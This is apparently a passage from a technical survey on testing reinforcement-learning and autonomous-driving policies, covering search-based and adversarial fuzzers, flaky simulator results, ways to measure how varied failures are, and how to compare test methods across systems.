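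MORLOT searches for several kinds of failure at once. In *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems*, Ul Haq, Shin and Briand (2022) used it to test TransFuser, then the highest-ranked publicly available policy on CARLA's leaderboard. They set six requirements: the car must stay in its lane, avoid vehicles, avoid pedestrians, avoid fixed objects, arrive on time, and obey traffic lights. At each step, MORLOT makes one small change to the vehicle in front, a pedestrian, the weather or the lighting, such as raising the vehicle's throttle by 0.1.

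MORLOT learns a separate table of Q-values for each requirement. For most requirements, the reward is one divided by the distance to a violation, or one million when a violation occurs. MORLOT chooses its next action from the table for the requirement with the highest latest reward among those not yet violated. In ten four-hour runs on each of three roads, it found violations of significantly more of the six requirements than random search did. Only MORLOT produced collisions with other vehicles or traffic-light violations, which Ul Haq and colleagues attributed to its better control of the vehicle in front.

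### A sensor setting that changed the result

*Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Giamattei, Biagiola and colleagues, 2024) repeated the experiment and found a simpler explanation. By default, the released code detected collisions differently for the two methods. MORLOT's runs used the simulator's collision sensors, while random search's runs registered a collision only if the calculated distance between two objects fell to zero. In most actual collisions, that distance stayed slightly above zero.

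The team ran each method 20 times per road and also gave random search the sensors. The table shows the average number of violations in four hours.

| Road | MORLOT | Random search with sensors | Random search without sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

When the methods used the same sensors, their results were statistically indistinguishable. Random search recorded an average of 9.2 collisions with the vehicle in front on the left turn alone when it used these sensors, but none on any road without them.

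MORLOT also had little chance to learn. Its code treated every new combination of 19 measurements, such as speeds and positions, as a separate state, so states hardly ever repeated. After finding violations of the easier requirements, it spent the rest of its time trying to make TransFuser hit fixed objects. TransFuser never hit one, but the reward for getting close was high.

Giamattei and colleagues then replaced the tables with a neural network, which can generalise between similar states, and rewarded only collisions with the vehicle in front. This adversary caused about twice as many collisions as random search on the straight road and the right turn. It caused fewer than random search on the left turn, where it learned to steer the front vehicle close to the tested car, which earned a reward at every step but seldom led to a crash.

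In most of the crashes the adversary caused, it drove the front vehicle into a roadside obstacle, leaving the vehicle's tail in the tested car's lane, where TransFuser hit it. Although the adversary created this hazard in an unusual way, vehicles often partly block a lane in ordinary driving, so the crashes revealed a weakness worth fixing.

### Several learned vehicles

Multi-agent reinforcement learning can train either the traffic used in a test or the driving policy being tested. In *MARL-OT*, Liang and Zheng (2025) used it to train three traffic vehicles together to approach and surround a target in a simplified world without roads. Training took 15 minutes. In the driving simulator MetaDrive, a program translates the vehicles' movements into ordinary manoeuvres such as braking and changing lanes. Once a vehicle is within 3.5 metres of the tested car, written rules control it instead.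 For example, a vehicle ahead in the next lane cuts in and then brakes, slows down or changes lanes again.

The team tested a policy trained by reinforcement and a hand-written driver called IDM, on seven kinds of road with two to four lanes. The learned policy had a safety violation in 19% to 46% of runs, and IDM in 9% to 35%. Liang and Zheng compared MARL-OT with other methods only on IDM and four-lane roads:

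| Road | MARL-OT | Vehicles trained separately | Genetic algorithm | Random testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 10.1% | 5.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Roundabout | 10.3% | 5.1% | 1.9% | 2.2% |
| Merge | 11.1% | 11.0% | 6.7% | 5.4% |
| T-junction | 11.1% | 4.7% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| Circular | 14.9% | 7.8% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Crossroads | 9.3% | 8.2% | 1.8% | 1.7% |
| Mixed | 13.0% | 7.9% | 0.5% | 0.8% |

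The improvement of up to 136% is the T-junction result. Averaged over all the roads, MARL-OT's violation rate is 60% higher than that of the separately trained vehicles. Joint training may not explain all of this difference, because the description of the separately trained vehicles includes only the translated manoeuvres and not the rules for cutting in. Testing separately trained vehicles with those rules would show how much joint training contributes. The definition of a violation also favours MARL-OT, since it requires at least two surrounding vehicles close to the tested car.

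The policy in these tests had learned to drive alone, whereas self-play trains a policy in traffic made up of copies of itself. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (2025) trained one on 1.6 billion kilometres of simulated driving without any human recordings. They reported that it outperformed earlier methods on three existing benchmarks and averaged 17.5 years of simulated driving between incidents. Random testing is still feasible at that rate if the simulator is fast enough. Theirs generated 42 years of driving per hour during training, and at that speed random testing would produce an incident about every 25 minutes.

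Self-play can teach a policy conventions that other drivers don't share. Two copies of the policy meeting at a narrow bridge may both have learned that the car going uphill waits, so they never collide, but a human driver may expect the opposite. Tests among copies would miss this problem. Recorded traffic contains human habits but can't respond to the policy, so a tester also needs reactive drivers that weren't in the policy's training. Trained adversaries can serve as these drivers.

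### Blame in aggressive traffic

Kuutti and colleagues criticise an earlier adversary that drove into the tested car from behind at high speed, because the adversary would be at fault and the crash would not necessarily reveal a weakness in the tested policy. They object similarly to a search that controlled pedestrians, because the pedestrians were to blame for most of the collisions it found.

Their own design largely avoids this. The adversary can only brake and accelerate within limits, and a driver who runs into the car in front is normally at fault. A follower that kept its two-second distance would have had room to stop even on a slippery road. Suppose both cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, and the one in front brakes at the maximum of 6 metres per second squared, stopping after 75 metres. With a friction coefficient of 0.4, the lowest in the tests, the follower can brake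 at about 3.9 metres per second squared and needs 115 metres to stop. The two-second gap adds 60 metres to the front car's 75, so the follower has 135 metres available. That leaves 20 metres, or about two thirds of a second, to react.

Several of MARL-OT's crashes are harder to interpret. If a vehicle cuts in 3.5 metres ahead at 15 metres per second and both cars then brake equally hard, the tested car has 0.23 seconds to react. In one of the published examples, the surrounding vehicles leave the tested car no free lane and it hits the one cutting in. Liang and Zheng say the car could not avoid a violation in such scenarios even when it responded promptly, yet they treat the scenarios as potential bugs. They are bugs only if the car could have avoided being trapped. Another example shows a clear fault, in which two vehicles collide beside the tested car and it never moves again, even though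 the road ahead clears.

IDM, the hand-written driver, can help separate avoidable failures from unavoidable ones. On the two-lane T-junction, IDM had violations in 27.3% of runs and the learned policy in 45.7%. If both faced the same mix of starting positions and the same rules for traffic, the best possible driver would fail in at most 27.3% of runs, apart from sampling error, so at least 18 percentage points of the learned policy's failure rate would be avoidable. To find out which failures were avoidable, the tester could put IDM in the same starting positions and let the adversaries react to it.

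Testers can reasonably call a crash realistic even if the other driver caused it, because drivers do cut in and brake. Liang and Zheng asked five experienced testers to rate a sample of violations from 1 (not realistic) to 5 (very realistic), and the median was above 4 for every kind of road. The violations rated low included one in which a vehicle seemed to block the tested car deliberately.

Crashes caused by other road users still matter. Giamattei and colleagues cite studies attributing more than 80% of accidents involving self-driving cars in California to other vehicles' manoeuvres. A tester can use aggressive traffic to measure how often a policy escapes danger that someone else creates, or how fast the car is travelling when it can't. Those results should be kept separate from policy faults. To limit trivial failures, Ul Haq and colleagues restricted the other road users so that,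 for example, a pedestrian couldn't run into the car.

### Crashes that vanish on a rerun

Developers usually have to reproduce a crash to fix it, and CARLA often prevents this. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) reports that a road user's path differed from its average by up to 59 centimetres across repeated runs of the same CARLA scenario, which is enough to turn a near miss into a crash. The deviation stayed within one centimetre only when the computer was at no more than 75% of its capacity and the run stopped at the first collision.

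Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin, in *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, measured how often such deviations change a test's result. They ran TransFuser++, a later version of TransFuser, ten times on each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes. The tests on 96 routes (43.6%) were flaky, meaning their results differed between runs. In MetaDrive, with a different policy and simpler scenarios, only 3 of 1,000 tests were flaky.

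The team called a test flaky if the number of infractions of any kind changed between runs, even if the car always failed, for example by hitting one vehicle in some runs and two in others. The share of tests that switched between pass and fail may therefore be lower than 43.6%. Vehicle collisions and slow driving varied most in number, red-light violations hardly varied, and stop-sign violations never did. A known defect in how this version of CARLA detects collisions may have contributed to the variation.

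On one route, the ten runs had six different results. In some runs, a background car accelerated past the tested car and cut in, causing a severe crash. In others, the background car changed lanes while still behind the tested car, which recovered from a lighter collision. On 217 of the 220 routes, the recorded runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the differences usually begin while CARLA is setting up the scene.

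Other studies have found flaky driving tests, at very different rates. Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023), in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, found them common across two simulators and five test set-ups. *Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1% to 5% of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and that the researchers discarded the flaky tests.

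A search for failures makes the problem more visible because it selects the runs that went badly. Suppose that, of 1,000 starting states, ten always lead to a crash and the other 990 do so 1% of the time. A tester who runs each state once will find about 20 crashes, and about half of them will probably not recur on a rerun. Discarding those would hide a real possibility that the policy crashes in 1% of ordinary situations. Counting all 20 as repeatable would also be wrong, so the tester needs to estimate a failure probability for each starting state that led to a crash, as with a stochastic policy.

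Flaky results also cause errors in programs that simplify a failing test. Delta debugging, the subject of *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026), removes parts of a test and reruns it to find which parts are necessary for the failure. If a crash occurs in only half the runs, removing an irrelevant parked car will appear to prevent it half the time, so the program needs repeated runs to determine which parts to keep.

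### From one simulator to another and to the road

A crash that recurs in every run may still depend on the simulator. The simulated tyres may grip less than real ones, or the rendered images may cause errors in a network trained on photographs. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* cites a study that attributes the gap between open-loop and closed-loop results partly to the difference between rendered and real images. A policy trained on real recordings can therefore fail in simulation for a reason that wouldn't arise on the road.

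One response, used in *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), is to run the same test in several simulators and give more weight to failures on which they agree. Suppose each of two simulators reproduces 80% of the failures that would happen on a real road and wrongly reports a failure in 10% of safe situations. If their errors are independent, they will agree on only 64% of the real failures, but they will both raise a false alarm in only 1% of safe situations. Independence is doubtful, however, because two simulators may share the same simplified model of tyres or pedestrians and therefore raise the same false alarms.

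Moving a test between simulators also takes work. Osikowicz and colleagues couldn't run TransFuser++ in MetaDrive without substantial changes, because the two simulators model sensors differently and use different data formats. If the adapted policy behaves differently, the tester has to determine whether the simulator or the adaptation caused the difference. Agreement between simulators also doesn't replace testing a real car. A tester could repeat a low-speed crash scenario on a closed track, with a foam target in place of the other vehicle.

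## When two failures count as different

Suppose one driving policy crashes a hundred times at the same junction because it overlooks cars coming from the left, and another crashes ten times, in ten places and for several reasons. The first policy has ten times as many crashes, but fixing one defect might remove all of them. Guided searches make such repetition likely because they keep altering starting states that came close to failure. In the parking task, Biagiola and Tonella found about twice as many failures with a genetic algorithm as by taking the best prediction from a random batch, but the failures were no more varied.

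Many testers therefore count distinct failures as well as the total. They can compare two failures by starting state, episode, final outcome or underlying cause, and the two may count as the same by one measure and different by another, as in these invented cases.

| Two crashes | Starting state | Episode | Final outcome | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car hits the same bus in the same way, but a parked van several streets away has moved | Different | Same | Same | Same |
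| The policy brakes too late on wet roads, so the car slides into a bus at a junction and leaves the road on a bend | Different | Different | Different | Same |
| The car drives straight into the same barrier, once because low sun blinds the camera and once because the network doesn't recognise the barrier's new colour | Different | Same, judging by positions and speeds | Same | Different |

A developer has to fix the cause of a failure, but the simulator records only the starting state, the episode and the outcome. Every method below therefore measures how varied the failures are by something other than their causes.

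### Curiosity in CureFuzz

He, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process*, describe CureFuzz, a fuzzer that replaces MDPFuzz's density model with two small neural networks. The target network T has random weights that never change, so it gives every state an arbitrary but fixed output. The predictor network P learns to reproduce those outputs for the states the search has met. The novelty of a state s is the predictor's error:

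‖T(s) − P(s)‖²

Suppose the target outputs 0.7 for a state and the predictor outputs 0.2, so the squared error is 0.25. After the predictor has trained on many similar states, it might output 0.68, which would reduce the error to 0.0004. A large error therefore suggests that the search has rarely reached similar states.

An episode's novelty is the average error over its states. Averaging avoids the long products that made MDPFuzz's densities explode or vanish, but it can hide one unusual moment in a long, otherwise ordinary drive.

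CureFuzz chooses each seed with a probability proportional to its energy:

e^(−αr) + e^(βi) + γd

Here r is the cumulative reward of the seed's episode and i is its novelty. To find d, the program makes a small change to the starting state, runs a second episode and measures how far apart the two final states are. α, β and γ weight the parts. The search therefore favours seeds with a low reward, an unfamiliar episode or an outcome that changes easily. The rule for adding altered starts to the pool is the same as MDPFuzz's, except that an episode counts as new if its prediction error exceeds a threshold.

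He et al. tested the five policies from the original MDPFuzz study for 12 hours each and repeated every experiment five times. To count distinct crashes, they divided each dimension of the state space into equal bins and counted the grid cells that contained a crash. The table gives averages for 100 bins per dimension.

| Policy | Crashes, MDPFuzz | Crashes, CureFuzz | Crashes, CureFuzz without curiosity | Distinct, MDPFuzz | Distinct, CureFuzz | Distinct, CureFuzz without curiosity |
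|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 120 | 295 | 46 | 30 | 89 | 27 |
| CARLA, imitation | 86 | 181 | 53 | 22 | 60 | 24 |
| ACAS Xu | 183 | 268 | 46 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| Coop Navi | 52 | 85 | 29 | 52 | 85 | 29 |
| BipedalWalker | 126 | 658 | 367 | 126 | 658 | 367 |

CureFuzz beat MDPFuzz on both counts in every row, but the number of distinct crashes depends heavily on the grid. For the reinforcement-learning driver in CARLA, CureFuzz found 89 distinct crashes and MDPFuzz found 30 with 100 bins, but only 10 and 9 with five bins. The grid must also leave out most of the 406 numbers that define a CARLA test case, so crashes that differ only in the omitted numbers count as the same. He and colleagues report that CureFuzz covered 8% of the five-bin grid, which no search could do if the grid had 5⁴⁰⁶ cells.

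In the last two rows, nearly every crash counts as distinct, so the distinct count is almost the same as the total. G-Model, the diffusion-based generator, found 185 crashes in Coop Navi, more than twice as many as CureFuzz. In He and colleagues' plot, G-Model's crashes lay close to the edge of the playing area, while CureFuzz's were more spread out. Almost all of G-Model's crashes still counted as distinct under the grid.

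These results address some of the doubts that the MDPFuzz replication raised about novelty guidance. Measuring curiosity takes little time. For the reinforcement-learning driver, CureFuzz spent 0.008 seconds per test on its own calculations, compared with 0.855 seconds for MDPFuzz. Without curiosity, CureFuzz found 44% to 84% fewer crashes, depending on the policy.

CureFuzz without curiosity is a weak baseline. It found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz for four of the five policies, whereas in the replication a fuzzer guided only by reward usually matched or beat MDPFuzz. The energy formula may be partly responsible. With α = 0.1, for example, the reward term is about 20 times as large for a seed with a reward of 20 as for one with a reward of 50. Without the curiosity term, the search may keep returning to a few seeds. If so, curiosity might help mainly by spreading the search over more seeds,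 which a tester could also do by choosing seeds more evenly.

The experiments by He and colleagues didn't include random testing. They also used MDPFuzz's released code, in which Mazouni and Gotlieb found the Coop Navi bugs. A comparison with random testing and the repaired reward-only fuzzer would be more convincing. In the tests by Lin and colleagues, CureFuzz found its first failure sooner than random testing in only two of the four environments.

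### A grid of behaviours

In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) compare failures by what the policy did during the episode. They use Quality-Diversity search to find many episodes that fail in different ways. Robotics researchers developed the method to find many good solutions that work differently.

The tester first chooses two measurements of behaviour and makes a grid with 50 intervals along each axis. In Lunar Lander, the axes are the spacecraft's horizontal position and vertical speed when it first touches the ground. The search algorithm, MAP-Elites, runs the policy from random starting states and places each start in the cell that matches the resulting behaviour. If two starts belong in the same cell, the algorithm keeps the one with the lower reward. It then alters starts from the grid, runs the policy from the altered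 starts and places them in the same way. MADRID searches for the football team's weaknesses in much the same way, with a grid based on the position of the ball.

Each cell keeps only its worst case, so a hundred nearly identical crashes can't fill the collection. But "worst" here means lowest reward, and the case with the lowest reward may not be a failure. In a driving test, a long wait in traffic could replace a crash in the same cell, so a tester should also save every failure separately.

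The team also tried Novelty Search, which ignores reward and looks only for unfamiliar behaviour. They gave each method 5,000 tests and repeated every experiment ten times. The table compares the number of failing starts each method found with the number random testing found.

| Environment | Axes of the grid | MAP-Elites | Novelty Search | MDPFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | Distance to the goal and angle of the body, averaged over the episode | +30% | +56% | +17% |
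| Lunar Lander | Position and vertical speed at first contact | up to +206% | up to +152% | about the same |
| Taxi | Actions before picking up the passenger and before the drop-off | up to +12% | −23% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing in all three environments. Novelty Search sometimes did better, but its results varied more between runs.

Finding more failures did not always mean finding more kinds of failure. In BipedalWalker, MAP-Elites and Novelty Search found more failures than random testing, but these fell into roughly the same number of cells. The number of cells containing a failure rose clearly only in Lunar Lander, by 189% with MAP-Elites and 138% with Novelty Search.

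Even that increase depends on the measure of variety. Mazouni and colleagues also compared the final states of the failed episodes, using the average distance from each final state to its three nearest neighbours. By this measure, the failures in Lunar Lander were up to 30% less varied than those from random testing. They attribute this to the spacecraft first touching down in many different places, then sliding towards the landing pad and hitting the same edge of the terrain. All these crashes may also have one cause if the policy always fails to stop the spacecraft sliding.

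The Lunar Lander result is still interesting because MDPFuzz had done no better than random testing there. MAP-Elites may have done better because it keeps failing starts in its grid and alters them, whereas MDPFuzz saves a failing start without returning it to the pool. The experiment can't separate the effect of reusing failing starts from the effect of the grid. Slightly altering a failing start may also move the touchdown point into a neighbouring cell, so some of the additional cells may contain near-copies.

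A person has to choose the axes, and the choice can change the result. Mazouni and colleagues tried four pairs of measurements in BipedalWalker, including the force on the robot's joints and how often both feet were off the ground. The advantage of MAP-Elites over random testing ranged from 11.5% to 30%. Novelty Search found 90% more failures than random testing with one pair and about 20% fewer with another.

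For a driving policy, a grid based on speed and position in the lane would put a crash in fog in the same cell as a crash in low sun if the car moved similarly in both. A grid based on weather and light would separate them but might group a rear-end collision with a sideswipe. He and colleagues left DeepHyperion, another grid-based method, out of their comparison because they didn't have suitable measurements for their environments or the expertise to design them.

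Using a grid also assumes that each start leads to one kind of behaviour. Mazouni and colleagues fixed all random events to ensure this and left random simulators to future work. In CARLA, the same start might land in different cells on different runs, and only some of those runs might fail.

### Looking for likely failures that differ

Running an episode to find its cell is expensive in a slow simulator. In *The Pursuit of Diversity*, Bartlett, Liem and Panichella avoid this by measuring variety in the starting configurations. Their tool, Indago-Nexus, keeps Indago's network for predicting failure from a configuration but gives the search two goals:

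1. Make the predicted probability of failure as high as possible.
2. Make the configuration as different as possible from those already selected.

These goals can conflict. Suppose configuration A has a predicted failure probability of 0.9 and a distance of 1 from earlier selections, B has 0.8 and 5, and C has 0.3 and 6. None of them beats another on both goals. A search that maximized only the predicted failure probability would choose A. Indago-Nexus can instead choose B, the "knee point", where a small improvement on one goal would make the other much worse. The program adds B to the archive and starts a new search. At the end, the tester runs the policy from every configuration in the archive.

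To count unique failures, the team compares the paths of the failed episodes. Principal component analysis first reduces each path to a few numbers that preserve much of the variation between paths. K-means clustering then groups the paths around K centres, and each group counts as one unique failure. The program increases K only if the separation between groups improves by at least 20%.

The table gives medians over 50 runs. Entropy measures how evenly the failures are spread over the groups, and it is zero if all the failures are in one group.

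| Task | Unique failures, Indago | Unique failures, Indago-Nexus | Entropy of configurations, Indago | Entropy of configurations, Indago-Nexus | Entropy of behaviour, Indago | Entropy of behaviour, Indago-Nexus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 3 | 5.5 | 62 | 57 | 34 | 72 |
| Parking | 5 | 7 | 0 | 64 | 49 | 62 |
| Humanoid | 1 | 1 | 29 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Indago-Nexus found 83% more unique failures in driving and 40% more in parking, but did not find more with the humanoid. The number of unique failures in driving varied widely between runs, with an interquartile range of six. In parking, total failures fell from 14.5 to 10 but included two more kinds, a trade a developer might accept.

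In driving, the search favoured varied tracks. The tracks on which the policy failed were no more varied than those Indago found, but the car's behaviour on them was more varied. In parking, Indago's failures typically came from a single group of configurations but fell into five groups by behaviour. The variety of the starting states therefore does not reliably indicate how varied the episodes are.

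The groups warrant some caution. The clustering combined very little, since it put ten parking failures into seven groups. The team also pads shorter paths with zeros to make them all the same length, so if two cars make the same mistake but one crashes five seconds earlier, the padding adds a difference between their paths.

For the humanoid, each episode's record contains only the robot's vertical movement, so a fall to the left and a fall to the right could look the same. Each run also produced only one or two failures, too few to reveal many kinds under any measure.

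Bartlett and colleagues also report that Indago-Nexus found its first failure 18% to 67% sooner than Indago. The 67% comes from the driving task, where they ran some configurations on a second, considerably faster computer, so the hardware may explain part of that difference.

### Forcing an opponent to change its strategy

Training several adversaries, as Kuutti and colleagues did for motorway driving, doesn't guarantee variety, because two of them can learn the same strategy. *Diversity-oriented testing for competitive game agent via constraint-guided adversarial agent training* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents AdvTest, a method that instead adds constraints while the adversary is learning. AdvTest has to determine which constraints are suitable, when to introduce one and which to add next.

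An adversary in a strategy game might always win by attacking in the first minute. A constraint against early attacks would make it look for another way to win. Ma and colleagues tested AdvTest on four StarCraft II maps and report that it exposed more varied failures than the methods they compared it with.

Constraining the adversary during training gives more direct control than a general reward for novelty, because a novel game may differ only in some irrelevant movement. But two winning strategies may exploit the same weakness. For example, a policy that never retreats might lose to both an early attack and a late ambush. The constraint could also exclude the attack that real opponents use most, so the tester should keep the adversary trained without it.

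### What the measures depend on

MASTest's distances between team failures, like the grids and clusters above, require someone to decide which features to compare and how much each one matters. Even the choice of units can change the groups. Consider three crashes:

| Crash | Position along the road | Speed in metres per second | Speed in kilometres per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 m | 10 | 36 |
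| B | 6 m | 10 | 36 |
| C | 0 m | 14 | 50.4 |

When speed is measured in metres per second, A is 4 units from C and 6 from B, so it is closer to C. In kilometres per hour, the distance from A to C becomes 14.4 while the distance to B stays at 6, so A is closer to B. Putting all features on a common scale removes the effect of the units, but it also makes an irrelevant feature count as much as an important one.

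A two-dimensional plot also distorts the distances between failures. At most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from each other, but in a space of 406 dimensions, 407 points can. A plot of many equally different crashes must therefore place some closer together than others. Mazouni and Gotlieb mapped failures with t-SNE, which is designed to keep near neighbours together but doesn't reliably preserve the distances between groups. A tester can use such a plot to choose which episodes to watch, but should check any apparent cluster against the original measurements.

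The level of detail matters as much as the distance. *ProbeAgent* (2026), a paper on language-model agents, sorts 961 failures into eight fixed categories and, separately, into finer groups based on descriptions of each error in its context. The 264 failures in the fixed category for incomplete work fall into 163 of the finer groups, and the largest finer group overall contains only 11 failures. Neither the number of categories nor the number of groups is the true number of defects. A developer planning the next month's work might prefer the broad categories, while someone repairing a particular error needs the finer groups.

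Another option, at least in simple environments, is to group failures by starting state. Where failures form connected blocks, as in Lin and colleagues' maps, a tester could count each block as one failure, however many tests landed in it. But neighbouring failures can come from different defects, and one defect can create several separate blocks.

### From kinds of failure to repairs

The number of distinct failures would be most useful to a developer if each kind needed its own repair. The closest test of this comes from He and colleagues, who took the crashes from one CureFuzz run on ACAS Xu, worked out by hand which actions would have avoided them, and retrained the networks. Before the repair, CureFuzz had found an average of 12 to 17 types of crash, depending on the number of bins. A new search after the repair found 55 crashes of four types, and they report a 73% reduction in crashes.

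The retraining used the whole set of crashes at once, so it can't show which crashes led to which improvement. Neither Mazouni and colleagues nor Bartlett and colleagues retrained their policies. None of the three teams checked whether failures in the same cell or cluster had the same cause.

In a more direct experiment, the tester would retrain the policy on one group of failures and then rerun all the others. If retraining on the hundred crashes at the junction also prevents the crash on a distant bend, the two may share a cause. If it prevents only the crashes at the junction, the groups may have different causes. The tester could repeat this for each group and combine any groups whose failures are prevented by the same retraining.

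Retraining might teach the policy to drive slowly everywhere, which would prevent crashes with many different causes and make them look like one failure. The policy might also memorise the junction without learning to look left, so the same defect would still cause crashes elsewhere, and these would look like separate failures. Retraining can also introduce new failures, as it did for Kang and colleagues. The tester therefore needs several retrained copies, and control copies given the same amount of extra training on ordinary episodes.

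For a policy that takes weeks to train, repeating this for every group may take too long. A faster check is to simplify each failing test by delta debugging. If a crash at a junction and a crash on a bend both reduce to a wet road and a late brake, a developer has good reason to try one repair for both before working on separate ones.

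## Comparing test methods across systems

Papers on policy testing usually report how many failures a method found. That number depends on simulator speed, session length and how failure is defined, so a higher count does not necessarily mean a better method or a worse policy.

### Counts and yields

Pang and colleagues ran MDPFuzz for 12 hours on each of their five policies. The average number of crashes it found differed only by a factor of two across policies, from 81 to 162, but the failure yield (crashes divided by the number of altered starting states) differed by a factor of about 300.

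| Policy | Altered starting states | Crashes | Yield | Tests per crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CARLA, reinforcement learning | 3,476.7 | 161.7 | 4.7% | 22 |
| CARLA, imitation | 3,166.7 | 88.0 | 2.8% | 36 |
| BipedalWalker | 6,602.0 | 124.0 | 1.9% | 53 |
| ACAS Xu | 161,542.7 | 135.7 | 0.084% | 1,190 |
| Coop Navi | 531,200.3 | 80.7 | 0.015% | 6,582 |

The counts are similar only because the simulators run at different speeds. Coop Navi ran about 150 times as many tests as CARLA in the same 12 hours. The true yields are somewhat lower than these because the table omits the extra episodes MDPFuzz runs to measure the sensitivity of the starts it keeps.

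A guided search steers testing toward failures, so its yield doesn't measure how often the policy fails in ordinary use. The reinforcement-learning driver's 4.7% yield doesn't mean that it crashes on one ordinary drive in 21. Episode length also affects the yield, since a robot that has to walk for 300 steps has more chances to fall than it would in 100.

The Coop Navi figure is the least reliable because of the bugs that Mazouni, Gotlieb and their co-authors found. The repaired code ran fewer than half as many tests. Halving the number of tests would double the yield to about 0.03%, but the crash count is also unreliable because it came from faulty starting states.

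### Hours or episodes

Kang and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of fuzzers for reinforcement-learning policies so far. They tested the updated MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, SeqDivFuzz, the diffusion-based G-Model, random testing, and the Quality-Diversity search of Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, which they call QDFuzz. They ran each method for 12 hours on one policy in each of three environments and repeated every run five times. In MountainCar, the methods could alter only the car's starting position. In BipedalWalker, they could alter all 15 numbers that describe the ground, and in CARLA, 63 of the 66 numbers that describe the route, the weather and the vehicles.

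The comparison used policies that seldom fail, with failure rates of 1.1%, 1.6% and 7.2% on random starts. A crash counted only if a second, stronger policy passed the same test. Two crashes counted separately if their starts or paths differed at all, so near-duplicates inflate every total in the table.

| Method | MountainCar, crashes | MountainCar, yield | BipedalWalker, crashes | BipedalWalker, yield | CARLA, crashes | CARLA, yield |
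|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 5,861 | 1.31% | 11,945 | 3.32% | 291 | 15.2% |
| Random testing | 5,731 | 0.91% | 8,026 | 1.81% | 157 | 6.6% |
| QDFuzz | 5,455 | 1.20% | 7,330 | 5.56% | 195 | 9.0% |
| G-Model | 1,210 | 0.49% | 1,050 | 1.04% | 188 | 7.9% |
| SeqDivFuzz | 1,048 | 1.21% | 97 | 1.32% | 77 | 3.8% |
| CureFuzz | 1,045 | 1.21% | 1,000 | 1.14% | 140 | 6.3% |

In MountainCar, random testing ranks second by number of failures found and fifth by yield, or failures per test, because it runs many tests but selects them poorly. In BipedalWalker, MDPFuzz finds the most failures and QDFuzz has the highest yield. In CARLA, the two rankings agree because the simulator is so slow that every method ran about 2,000 tests.

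A simple formula connects the two measures. If an episode takes t seconds, the method's own calculations add c seconds per test, and y is the yield, then

crashes per hour = 3,600 × y / (t + c)

In BipedalWalker, random testing took about 0.10 seconds per test. MDPFuzz added 0.02 seconds to that, and QDFuzz added 0.23. With the yields in the table, QDFuzz would overtake MDPFuzz once an episode took more than about 0.3 seconds. A developer with a slower walking simulator might therefore do better with QDFuzz, even though it found over 4,000 fewer crashes than MDPFuzz in this comparison. This estimate assumes that the yields would stay the same over a much shorter search, which may not be true.

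The ranking of methods can also depend on when the session ends. Kang and colleagues measured the area under each method's curve of crashes against time, which is larger for a method that finds its crashes early. In MountainCar, QDFuzz had a larger area than random testing but finished with fewer crashes, so it must have been ahead for part of the session. CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz discard seeds quickly, so they stopped early, within four hours in MountainCar and eight in BipedalWalker. A shorter session would have helped them, but not enough to match random testing. At its average pace, random testing would have found about 1,900 crashes in MountainCar after four hours, compared with just over 1,000 for each of them.

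CureFuzz also found exactly 1,000 crashes in each of the five BipedalWalker runs, the same as its number of initial seeds. Most likely, each seed can yield at most one crash. If so, the crash count reflects the number of seeds more than the quality of the search.

CureFuzz found 1,000 crashes, while random testing, which draws starts at random, found eight times as many. Without random testing in the comparison, CureFuzz's result would look good.

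### Costs outside the session

Many methods need preparation, and papers differ on whether they count it as testing effort. Pang and colleagues spent two hours sampling seeds before the 12-hour test began. Lin and colleagues left MDPFuzz's 2,000 seed episodes out of their comparison with PRT. G-Model requires training a diffusion model, and QDFuzz requires a person to choose which behaviours to measure.

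Suppose a method needs ten hours to train a predictor and then finds a failure every ten minutes, while random testing finds one every hour. After 12 hours, both have found 12 failures. After 24 hours, the method has found 84 and random testing 24. A paper that counted only the time after training would report a sixfold advantage however long the tests ran. Counting all ten training hours against a single policy would understate the method's advantage if the developer could reuse the predictor for the policy's next version.

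Uesato and colleagues' method reduced the number of episodes needed to test a humanoid by a factor of more than 3,000, but it reduced the time by a factor of 61 when they included training the predictor.

Needing access to the policy's internals is another drawback, and it makes a method's better results harder to interpret. Gross and colleagues compared DisQ, which uses the agents' Q-values, with random testing and a genetic algorithm, neither of which uses them. DisQ's advantage might come from measuring disagreement between the agents or just from having their Q-values. A useful extra baseline would test the starting states where the agents' average expected reward is lowest. If it did as well as DisQ, disagreement would not explain DisQ's advantage.

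### The machine, the code and the definition of a failure

Pang et al. and Kang et al. each ran MDPFuzz on BipedalWalker for 12 hours, with the same kind of policy and episodes of up to 300 steps.

| BipedalWalker, 12 hours of MDPFuzz | Pang and colleagues | Kang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | 6,602 | 359,301 |
| Crashes | 124 | 11,945 |
| Yield | 1.9% | 3.3% |

The crash counts differ almost a hundredfold, while the yields are within a factor of two. Hardware can affect crash counts when the budget is in hours, but Pang and colleagues had the newer graphics card, so much of the difference in speed probably comes from the software. Kang and colleagues used a version of MDPFuzz updated after the replication study.

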